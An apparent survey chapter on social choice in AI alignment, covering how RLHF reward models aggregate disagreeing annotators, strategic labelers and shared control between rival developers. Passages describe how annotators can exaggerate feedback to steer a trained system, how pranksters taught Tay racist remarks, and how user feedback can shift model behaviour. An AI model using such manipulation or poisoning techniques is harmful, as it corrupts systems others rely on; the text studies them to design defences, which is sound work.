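*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a standard way to train a chatbot on people's judgements. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a *reward model*, which gives each response a score *r*, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula for fitting the scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

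P(*a* beats *b*) = *e*^*r*(*a*) / (*e*^*r*(*a*) + *e*^*r*(*b*))

The formula assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality and sometimes make mistakes. If they want different things, fitting the formula treats their disagreement as noise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens in that case. They proved that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count. Consider five people and three responses:

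| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | A | B | C |
| Two people | B | C | A |

A majority of three to two prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. But B wins the Borda count with 7 points (two first places and three second places), ahead of A with 6 (three first places) and C with 2. B also wins on the comparison data. If everyone compares every pair, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these shares, with C's score set at 0, gives B about 1.55 and A about 1.24, so RLHF would push the chatbot towards B. The fitted model also predicts that only 42% of people will choose A over B, when 60% do.

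B wins only because C is included. Everyone ranks C immediately below B, as they might if C were a clumsier wording of the same answer. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. Voting theorists call near-duplicates like C *clones*. Conitzer and colleagues think clones matter more for chatbots than for elections, because a model can easily generate several versions of one answer, and they note that the Borda count handles clones badly.

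The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of responses drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem is best read as describing what the method tends towards.

Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. Suppose, with invented figures, that hearing about the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 50 units for the other 20%. Mentioning the grants would then raise average utility by 9.2 units, but responses that mention them would lose four comparisons out of five.

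Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The fitted scores do rank responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent of one another and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions about the grants vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

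The loss of information can lead a reward model to score harmful answers too highly. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not show which criterion applied to each pair. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, and one trained on the combined data did so in 25.1%. The researchers also trained a version that estimates a range of scores for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of that range, which penalizes answers that people disagree about, reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

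### Choosing the rule deliberately

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of voting rules that computers learn from data, describes the formula used in training as a "hidden ballot box". Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make this hidden voting explicit, and they propose two places to do it.

One option is to combine people's preferences before training the chatbot. A jury, rather than one annotator, ranks the responses to each prompt. The developer chooses a rule for combining the rankings and trains the reward model on the result. A more ambitious version trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. The developer then simulates ratings from a sample that represents everyone the system affects, and combines them. This could correct for annotators who are unlike the public, but the predictions might be wrong about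 people whom the training data barely cover.

Preferences can also be combined when the chatbot answers. The system writes many candidate responses, simulates a vote among representative people and returns the winner. It could also return several answers that together cover what people want, or pick one at random using probabilities set by the vote. Conitzer and colleagues think varying the answer to a controversial question may be fairer than always giving the same one.

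Simulated voters make such schemes practical, but they put an AI system between people and the decision. Critch warns against leaving questions about social choice to future AI systems, because people would become less able to check whether the answers were reasonable. This is a reason to keep collecting real votes and to compare the simulated votes with them regularly.

Before choosing a rule for combining preferences, developers must decide who has a say. They might sample people as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people delegate their feedback to others. They must decide whether everyone counts equally, since it may be sensible to give experts more weight on some topics. They could also treat ethical principles as the voters, so that one "voter" ranks responses by honesty and another by harmlessness.

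People who disagree can also use separate AI systems. Conitzer and colleagues point out that these systems may conflict, and suggest avoiding systems with competing goals where possible. That is hard when the systems belong to rival firms. In the contract-review game, a better rule for combining wishes inside each firm helps only if it counts the wishes of people who bear the harm, for instance by giving the firm's customers a vote.

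### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count respects unanimity, a property called *Pareto optimality*. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets more points. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that reward models can violate it. They also tested *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires a procedure to choose the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. In the five-person example that ranking is A, B, C, and the Borda count fails to choose it.

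Ge and colleagues assume that each response has a fixed list of numerical features and that the reward model scores it by a weighted sum of them. Each person is assumed to rank all the responses, also by a weighted sum of these features. They prove that, under these conditions, the standard Bradley-Terry method and a broad class of similar methods fail both tests on some sets of responses. Complete rankings are more than any developer collects, so the failure isn't due to a lack of data.

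Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one person. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, measured relative to a plain answer. Response *a* scores 1 for detail and 0 for warmth, *b* scores 0 for both, and *c* scores −0.1 for detail and 0.1 for warmth. The person gives detail a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 1, and so values *a* at 0.5, *b* at 0 and *c* at 0.05. The reward model has its own two weights, whose squares must sum to 1. Because *a* is so different from the others, getting the comparisons with *a* right reduces the error most. The best weights are close to 1 for detail and 0.06 for warmth. Response *c* then scores about −0.09, below *b*, although the person prefers *c* to *b*.

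The limit on the weights is artificial when there is one voter, but disagreement among several voters has a similar effect. A large gap between two responses' scores incurs a heavy penalty for each voter who prefers the lower-scoring one, so the model can emphasize only some features.

Ge and colleagues devised a rule that avoids the problem. It counts how many other responses each response beats by majority vote. It puts the response with the most wins first, if a weighted sum of features can produce a ranking with that response on top, and fills the remaining places in the same way. It also never ranks a response below one that everybody considers worse. It can be computed reasonably quickly, but it requires the majority's preference on every pair and which preferences are unanimous. They suggest estimating these from samples. They present the rule as theory and don't claim that it trains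 better chatbots.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more flexible reward models can still violate unanimity, including those that score responses with a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of any fixed width with suitably bounded parameters. Changing the data worked better. A weighted-sum model respects unanimity if the comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space, the distance between the two responses is the same in every pair, and some further assumptions hold, but it can still contradict a consistent majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violates both conditions less often than the Bradley-Terry method on artificial and real preference data.

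These proofs show that training can go wrong, but not how often it does. Unanimity is rare among thousands of annotators, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that it matters more when the voters are a few written principles. A reward model that prefers the less helpful and more toxic of two answers is wrong by any standard.

### How much average utility training can lose

Another way to judge a method is by how much worse off it leaves people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get as little as half the average utility that was possible.

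They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which settles the question of scale that troubled Ana and Ben. They also assume that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own. Someone with utilities *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*) chooses *x* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))), where *β* measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If each person makes only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

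*D* = (*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*β*)).

When training can choose any response, RLHF acts as a Borda count, and its distortion is at most *D*². The table shows the results of these formulas for three values of *β*.

| *β* | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
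| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices lead to worse guarantees because mistakes carry information. If people often choose the response they like less when the two are nearly equal, but seldom do so when one is much better, the frequency of their choices shows how strongly they prefer one to the other. If they never make mistakes, their choices show only how they rank the responses.

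The lower limit comes from a population that comparisons cannot distinguish from one with no favourites. When *β* = 5, for example, about 2.5% of the population values response *a* at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value *a* at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses *a*, the second chooses it slightly less than half the time, and every comparison comes out at 50%. Yet *a* gives about two and a half times the average utility of any other response. If there are many responses, a developer who sees only these percentages will almost certainly fail to pick *a*.

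*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lower limit. It searches for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, which corresponds to a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. In the five-person example, it would always choose A, because A beats both rivals. It doesn't protect every minority with intense preferences, as the population with 2.5% enthusiasts shows, but no other method could guarantee a better result in that case.

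RLHF does worse when training must keep the chatbot close to its starting point, which developers usually require so that it doesn't drift into nonsense. Gölz and colleagues construct cases where its distortion grows exponentially with *β*. In these cases, annotators mostly compare two responses, *a* and *b*, with a popular third one, *c*, and rarely with each other. The reward model therefore ranks *a* and *b* in the wrong order. This would do no harm if the chatbot could switch to *c*, but its starting version almost never produces *c*, so training pushes it towards the worse of the other two.

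The construction requires a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the chatbot usually produces. Developers often sample the compared responses from the chatbot itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of responses match exactly. Their verdict on RLHF is also disputed. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a later paper whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

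A system can do well on average and still serve one group badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to every group on a list the developer draws up in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their method gives people different responses depending on their groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

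This works because a chatbot can give Ana one answer and Ben another. If half of all users value only response *x* and half value only *y*, any single policy satisfies half of them on average, while a personalized one can satisfy everyone. Personalization can't give people different outcomes when they share one decision, as in the earlier example, where the office gets either a kitchen or chairs. The same is true of decisions about shared land, water or air, which are the resources that run out in the production web.

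### Two trials with the public

Two projects have tried to combine the views of real people. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the first and described it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). Anthropic already used *constitutional AI*, in which a model, in place of human annotators, compares responses using a written list of principles. Anthropic's own staff had written that list. For the trial, about 1,000 US adults used Polis, an online platform for large discussions, to propose 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

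Polis groups participants who vote alike. The organizers scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agreed, which favoured statements with support across the groups. With two groups, a statement that 80% of each group supports scores 0.64, and one with 100% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.5. Small and large groups count equally, which is again a choice of weights. Participants split over whether an AI system should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so neither side's principle made the list. Anthropic's staff then merged similar statements and rewrote them for training.

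Roughly half the ideas in the public's list were also in Anthropic's. Anthropic trained one model on each list. The two models scored about the same on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. So public input didn't make the model less useful, but a single trial with small differences can't show that it would make one safer.

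In the second project, *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a statement. The members criticize it, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it. This is close to the simulated votes that Conitzer and colleagues propose, except that real people get to respond before the process ends.

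The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together by the end. The researchers also tried the system with a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population. The preference over human mediators is modest, and endorsing a statement requires much less sacrifice than giving up money or power because a group has voted for it.

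OpenAI later took a similar approach with its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. In *Collective Alignment* (2025), it compared the document with the judgements of more than 1,000 people from around the world and changed some passages where the two differed. Both companies treated the public's input as advice and decided for themselves what to adopt. Conitzer and colleagues hope that broader input will increase people's acceptance of AI systems, but that may depend on whether a company has to follow the advice.

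### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the starting point, because they consider them a poor record of what people value. People often work out what they prefer only when someone asks, and they may have no settled way to trade off goods such as friendship and fairness. When someone chooses between two answers, the choice also doesn't show their reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected agree on those standards.

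The Pell Grant example supports them. A school counsellor who stopped mentioning the grants because most students found them boring would be doing the job badly, and we don't need to add up utilities to see that. Conitzer and colleagues also accept that stated preferences can mislead, citing a study in which people became indecisive about who should receive a kidney. But they worry about developers who "correct" people's answers to match their supposed true values, since a developer could use the same power to remove opinions it finds inconvenient.

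The best reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that people disagree about standards too. Somebody must decide which standards to adopt and what to do when two conflict, as honesty and harmlessness sometimes do. Social choice theory covers such decisions, because its methods can combine judgements and approvals as well as preferences. Participants in Anthropic's trial voted on standards, and the organizers still needed a scoring rule to decide which to keep.

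## Getting truthful information from principals who gain by exaggerating

Most methods for combining preferences assume that people report them honestly, but someone who understands the method can often do better by lying. In the earlier example with five people, B beats A in the Borda count by 7 points to 6. If two of the three people who like A best falsely rank B last, B falls to 5 points and A wins. Training a chatbot on comparisons works much like a Borda count, so its annotators have the same incentive to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore treats collecting feedback as a mechanism design problem.

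In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) modelled a robot that learns by watching several people, each of whom wants to steer it. Critch joined the group for a follow-up later that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020). Both are short workshop papers about simple models.

### How a second principal changes the game

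In an assistance game with one human, the human and the robot share a payoff, so the human benefits from being informative. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the game, gives an example in which a robot learns from a person's route across a map with two rewarding places. The person would take a different route if nobody were watching, and visits both places only because this helps the robot understand them better.

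With several humans, the game runs as follows:

1. Each human *i* has a private reward function *Rᵢ*, which scores every action in every situation.
2. The humans act first. Each provides a demonstration *τᵢ*, a sequence of situations and actions.
3. The robot observes the demonstrations but not the rewards, and infers what the humans want.
4. The robot acts. It tries to maximize a combination of everyone's true rewards, usually the sum.

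Human *i* wants to maximize

*β* × *Rᵢ*(own demonstration) + *Rᵢ*(what the robot does).

The weight *β* measures how much the person cares about the demonstration's direct consequences, compared with the robot's later behaviour. If the demonstration is only a message to the robot, *β* is 0.

The robot's objective is *R*₁ + *R*₂, but the first human cares only about *R*₁. Their objectives still overlap on anything both humans agree on, such as not breaking the furniture. Where the humans disagree, each gains by shifting the robot's estimate towards their own wishes.

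### Exaggeration under an averaging rule

Suppose Ana wants the office lights at 0.2 of full brightness and Ben wants them at 0.6. Each demonstrates a setting between 0 and 1, and the robot sets the lights to the average of the two. A person's loss is the squared distance between the final setting and their ideal, and demonstrating a setting doesn't add to it.

| | Ana shows | Ben shows | Final setting | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Total loss |
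|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Only Ben exaggerates | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Both exaggerate | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If Ana is honest, Ben can get exactly what he wants by showing 1. Ana's best reply is to show 0, and then neither can do better, because each is at an end of the dial's range. The total loss is a quarter higher than if both were honest, but Ben is better off because he has 0.4 of room to exaggerate and Ana has only 0.2.

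Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that when people vote strategically under an averaging rule, a median formula gives the outcome. For two people with equal weight and a range from 0 to 1, the outcome is the median of 0.5 and their two ideals.

### Fooling a feature-matching learner

Some widely used methods of learning from demonstrations take averages in this way. They describe behaviour by *features*, measurable quantities such as distance travelled or time spent in a room. The learner looks for a reward function whose policy has, on average, the same feature totals as the demonstrations.

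Fickinger and colleagues showed in the follow-up how one demonstrator can exploit this. With *N* demonstrators, a person whose ideal policy has the feature total *f* should aim to show

*N* × *f* − (the sum of the others' totals).

For Ben this is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1, as in the table. If the ideal lie is impossible, the person shows the feasible behaviour closest to it. A computer can find that behaviour quickly even in large problems, because finding it is a standard least-squares problem. The difficulty of working out how to manipulate the rule therefore offers no protection here, though voting theorists have hoped it would protect some voting rules.

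The first paper tested a similar calculation on a small grid with three features and 40 time steps, and found that the value of lying depended on how much the principals disagreed. One simulated human cared about the first two features. Honesty was the best strategy when the other human cared only about the first feature, but the calculation found a misleading route that did better when the other cared only about the third.

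A manipulator also needs to know roughly what the others will report. In laboratory elections using the Borda count, Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, found surprisingly little manipulation, even by voters who knew more than others about people's preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when voters could see the others' actual votes. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) asked people to divide a budget by averaging their proposals, and participants made extreme proposals when the best strategy was easy to see. Keeping feedback secret may therefore deter casual manipulation, but it is less likely to stop a company that can estimate the others' feedback and calculate its best strategy.

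### Gibbard's theorem

Could the robot use a better rule than averaging? Arrow's theorem limits how a group can combine honest rankings. A theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1978 limits the rules under which people have no reason to be dishonest. Fickinger and colleagues apply it by treating demonstrations as votes and the robot's possible courses of action as candidates. When demonstrations have no consequences of their own, every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over rules of two kinds:

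- **Duple rules** allow only two outcomes, whatever people want.
- **Unilateral rules** let one person choose from a set of outcomes, or of lotteries over outcomes, and ignore everybody else.

(Technically, the theorem concerns demonstrations that are each the best choice for a whole range of preferences, and not just for one exact set of numbers.)

Drawing a name from a hat and obeying that person is strategy-proof, meaning no one can gain by lying. With Ana and Ben, the lights end up at 0.2 or 0.6, and the total loss is 0.16 either way. That is worse than the 0.10 they lose when both lie, so a rule that guarantees honesty can produce a larger total loss than one under which people lie.

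Gibbard's theorem assumes that people might have any preferences. It doesn't apply to the middle-value thermostat because each flatmate's preferences have a single peak, at their favourite temperature. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) recounts Hervé Moulin's 1980 proof that, with such preferences, the strategy-proof rules that treat everyone equally and waste nothing are exactly the generalized medians. These rules take the middle of people's favourites and some values the designer fixes in advance. If the designer adds the fixed value 0.5, Ana and Ben have no reason to lie, but the lights still end up at 0.5.

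Fickinger and colleagues doubt that robots can use this solution, because preferences over real tasks often have several peaks. Someone may want the kitchen cleaned before breakfast or after dinner but not at noon. They also rule out the payments between people and the robot that auctions would use to avoid the problem.

### Giving demonstrations consequences

One solution is for the robot to learn people's preferences from choices that affect their own rewards. A game is *collegial* if the humans earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work. Suppose each person makes one choice, the robot makes one choice, and all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. Rewards from a person's own choice are multiplied by a weight *β*, so a person who lies by choosing a worse option loses at least *β* and can gain at most *M* from the robot's choice. If *β* is greater than *M*, no one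 can gain by lying, whatever rule the robot uses. When rewards are not whole numbers, *β* must exceed *M*/*γ*, where *γ* is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best.

The condition is hard to meet, especially for longer tasks. If rewards go up to 10, a person must care more than ten times as much about their own demonstration as about what the robot does. The follow-up defines *M* as the largest reward for a single step, but a robot that acts for 40 steps could deliver up to 40 times as much, and the argument holds only if *β* exceeds that total. In the grid experiment, the strategic human became honest when *β* was above 100.

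Smaller weights can still help. Ana and Ben can adjust the lights by any amount, so there is no smallest gap between settings, and no finite *β* makes them fully honest. Suppose each has to work for a while under the setting they demonstrate. If *β* is 1, Ana's best choice is to show 0.1 and Ben's is to show 0.7. If *β* is 10, they show 0.19 and 0.61. In both cases the exaggerations cancel out and the robot chooses 0.4, as it would if they were honest. This depends on both of them minding the trial period equally.

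The follow-up also analyses a vote among three people with three options. Each person's utilities add up to 1, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Consider a voter with utilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, when the other two have voted for her second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 on average. Voting for her second choice makes it win and is worth 0.4, so she should lie. Now suppose *β* is 1, so that she also receives the utility of whatever she votes for. Honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she should be honest. Across all possible utilities, the share for which lying can pay falls from 1/3 to 1/9. (The first paper gives 1/9 as the size of the reduction, but the correct figure for that is 2/9.)

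Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from users' tweets. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because abusive posts would have harmed the people who wrote them. But reputational harm differs from the harm in the model, where a false demonstration leaves Ben in light that is too bright for him. An unpopular statement from a work account can damage a person's reputation even when it is sincere, so relying on work accounts could suppress honest minority views along with pranks.

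### Several people at the controls

The first paper studies a *bandit apprentice*, named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing repeatedly among slot machines. Each person knows how much they gain from each lever. In every round, a robot either pulls a lever itself or asks one person to pull one. It sees which lever they choose but not how much they gain. It tries to minimize *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always pulling the lever that is best for the group.

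If a robot serves one person who reliably picks their favourite lever, it can copy them and have no regret. With several people, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even if everyone is honest. Suppose two people value three levers at 0.6, 0.4, 0 and at 0, 0.4, 0.6. The middle lever is best on average, but neither person ever pulls it. The robot therefore needs to know how much each person values the possible compromises, as well as which lever they like most.

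Long demonstrations discourage lying. Suppose someone's favourite lever is worth 0.6 and their next best 0.4, and the robot will pull one lever once at the end. Lying can gain them at most 0.6, and each false pull loses them at least 0.2. If they pull levers more than 30 times, lying on more than 10% of pulls loses them more than it could gain. If the robot counts only each person's most frequent choice as their vote, more than six pulls each are enough to discourage a false vote, since a person would have to lie at least half the time to change their vote.

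These numbers are for a robot that acts only once after it has learned. If it pulled the lever 1,000 times, a person could gain up to 600 by lying, and each person would need more than 6,000 pulls before their vote was reliably honest, so the people would do most of the pulling.

To find compromises, the robot can refuse to carry out a choice the same person has already made. Someone who prefers rewards sooner will then pick their favourite first, their second favourite next, and so on, which reveals their whole ranking. The robot gives a lever 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, and chooses a lever with probability proportional to its points. It also has an even chance of stopping earlier and choosing at random. In the example with two people, the middle lever wins about 30% of the time. The procedure's distortion grows no faster than √(*M* log *M*),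 where *M* is now the number of levers, so the guarantee is weak when there are many levers.

### What strategy-proof training costs

Annotators who compare chatbot answers are close to the case where *β* is 0, since their clicks have little effect on their own lives. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who want to influence the finished system. It proves that two existing methods for learning from diverse labelers are not strategy-proof, and that with one of them a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The proof uses a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose the only answer that suits one labeler happens to have many footnotes. By claiming to love footnotes, that labeler can make the system choose this answer, and the others don't oppose it because they are indifferent to footnotes.

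Strict strategy-proofness can also greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* labelers, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable average utility. Suppose ten labelers all value answer *y* at almost 1. One of them values *x* very slightly more, and the other nine value *x* at 0. A method that always chooses the answer that one labeler prefers will choose *x*, giving an average utility of about 0.1, while *y* would have given about 1.

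One proposed method accepts a small incentive to lie. It estimates each labeler's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, so one person's exaggeration about a feature such as footnotes hardly matters. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, provided those comparisons cover the relevant behaviour well.

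The loss of quality has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k* as the number of labelers, *k*, grows. The other comes from imprecise estimates and is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. If a developer doubles the number of labelers, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. The factor of *k* in the second part remains even if all the labelers want the same thing.

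The method also assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, but a chatbot can hardly give more detail without making its answers longer. The proof relies on the middle labeler being close to the average one, which isn't true in the Pell Grant example, where a minority has much more at stake.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds additional strategy-proof rules by assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The system can hold a separate vote on every prompt with two possible answers and count only which answer each person prefers. Exaggerating is useless because a vote doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. The developer can use majority rule or have the chatbot give each answer in proportion to its votes. Under the second rule, if 70% of people prefer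 the shorter answer, the chatbot gives it 70% of the time. On average, this has the same effect as picking a person at random for each prompt and obeying them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that ordinary RLHF approaches a rule of this kind if labelers never make mistakes and the training prompts match those in use. This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study systems that estimate how strongly people feel and pick the policy with the highest estimated welfare. Real labelers do make mistakes, and an honest labeler who only slightly prefers one answer will choose it perhaps 60% of the time. Developers can use these mistakes to measure how strong preferences are, but a strategic labeler can then fake a strong preference by choosing the preferred answer every time.

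Selecting a person at random and following their preference ignores how strongly people feel, which can greatly reduce the total benefit. If 80% of students would rather not hear about Pell Grants, this method mentions the grants only 20% of the time and gives a fifth of the benefit of always mentioning them. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss from random selection has no upper limit in the worst case. The loss was limited in their four datasets of human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because majorities with weak preferences rarely faced minorities with intense ones. In the chatbot data from 2,387 annotators, random selection still left some people worse off than a model that chose answers at random would have. So did RLHF and the policy with the highest average utility.

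*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats strict strategy-proofness as too restrictive and instead limits what groups can gain by lying. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give more weight over time to labelers who prove accurate. This suits questions with right answers, but people who simply want different things can't be ranked by accuracy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers payments, including schemes that reward honest opinions when nobody can check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and Fickinger and colleagues point out that people's willingness to pay also depends on their wealth.

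### Feedback in deployed systems

Deployed chatbots differ from these models in several ways, some of them favorable. Many users aren't trying to steer the system. In a survey of ChatGPT users, *Constraining Participation* (2024) found that 84% of respondents had submitted feedback, mostly about how well the chatbot performed. However, a strategy-proof rule doesn't guarantee honesty. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that participants may not recognize, trust or follow the honest strategy even when it is the best.

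A more serious problem is that the models assume a fixed group of people with a fixed amount of influence. The Tay pranksters sent many messages as well as extreme ones, and Fickinger and colleagues mainly address the extreme ones. Using a median limits the influence of one liar, but not of someone who controls more than half the accounts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that earlier work usually assumes contracted, professional annotators, and proposes a check for unvetted users. The developer sometimes shows users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and gives more weight to users who prefer the stronger model's answers. This would filter out careless users, but a strategic user could answer the easy comparisons correctly and lie about the contested ones. This matters because *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that feedback from ordinary users can change a model's behaviour for everyone.

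Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees become approximate if the features shift because training changes how the model represents its answers, or if the chosen features leave out something people care about.

Developers could make feedback more collegial by learning from what people do with an answer, such as whether they send an email a chatbot has drafted, rather than from which button they press. Users would then lose something by giving a false signal. But a chatbot that learns from a few thousand emails may go on to write millions, and whether users gain by lying depends on how much their own actions affect them compared with the system's later actions.

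That balance shifts further as AI systems take over more of the work. People reveal their preferences reliably in a collegial game because their own actions produce much of what they get. Once the companies in the production web have replaced their workers, people can still state what they want, but they have far fewer ways to show it through actions that require some sacrifice.

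## Sharing one system between principals who disagree or compete

Unlike the people in an assistance game, who already share a robot, rival companies and governments can each build their own system. If control of a powerful system is hard to share, whoever builds it decides how to use it, so competitors have a reason to race to build it first and to skimp on safety. Critch and Krueger think this pressure would ease if several parties could easily direct one system together, for example by giving it their separate beliefs and values as inputs. Research on multi/single delegation could then prevent a dangerous multi/multi situation.

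ARCHES calls this aim Objective 7.2, *avoiding races by sharing control*. It depends partly on Objective 7.1, *facilitating collaborative governance*, which means making it easier for parties overseeing AI to exchange reliable information and commitments. It also supports Objective 7.3, *reducing idiosyncratic risk-taking*, which means letting the parties restrain one another from gambles that only one of them wants to take.

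Principals will share an AI system only if sharing looks better to them than building their own. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, pointed out that rivals who can't agree on a policy for a joint system, or who find the bargaining too complicated, will build separate ones. If they do, it no longer matters whose values the joint system should have served.

### Two teams that both expect to win

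Suppose two teams are competing for a prize worth 1, and racing carries a 30% risk of an accident that destroys the prize for both. If each team thinks it has a 50% chance of winning if there is no accident, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to each. If they could instead build one system together without the accident risk, an even split of control would be worth 0.5 to each, so both would prefer to share.

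Now suppose each team is 80% sure that it would win. They can't both be right, but each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from racing, so it refuses the even split. No other fixed split works either, because each team wants at least 0.56 and there is only 1 to divide.

The deal fails because the teams disagree about which of them is stronger. Unequal strength alone would not prevent a deal. If both teams agreed that the stronger one had an 80% chance of winning, the stronger would expect 0.56 from racing and the weaker 0.14, so a 70/30 split would leave both better off.

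Critch and Krueger's direction 23, on moderating disagreements about facts, offers one remedy. A trusted third party helps the teams work out who would probably win, and the joint venture gives that team slightly more influence. Some theory supports this approach. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing once each knows what the other now believes. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that such reasoners can reach near-agreement by exchanging a modest number of messages. But rival laboratories may start from different assumptions, and the evidence that would settle their disagreement is probably what they most want to keep secret.

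Another remedy is to let control depend on later evidence. The joint project could test both teams' designs and give 75% of the control to the team whose design does better. If each team is 80% sure that its own design will win, it expects 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, which is more than the 0.56 it expects from racing. Both teams would sign for any winner's share above 60%.

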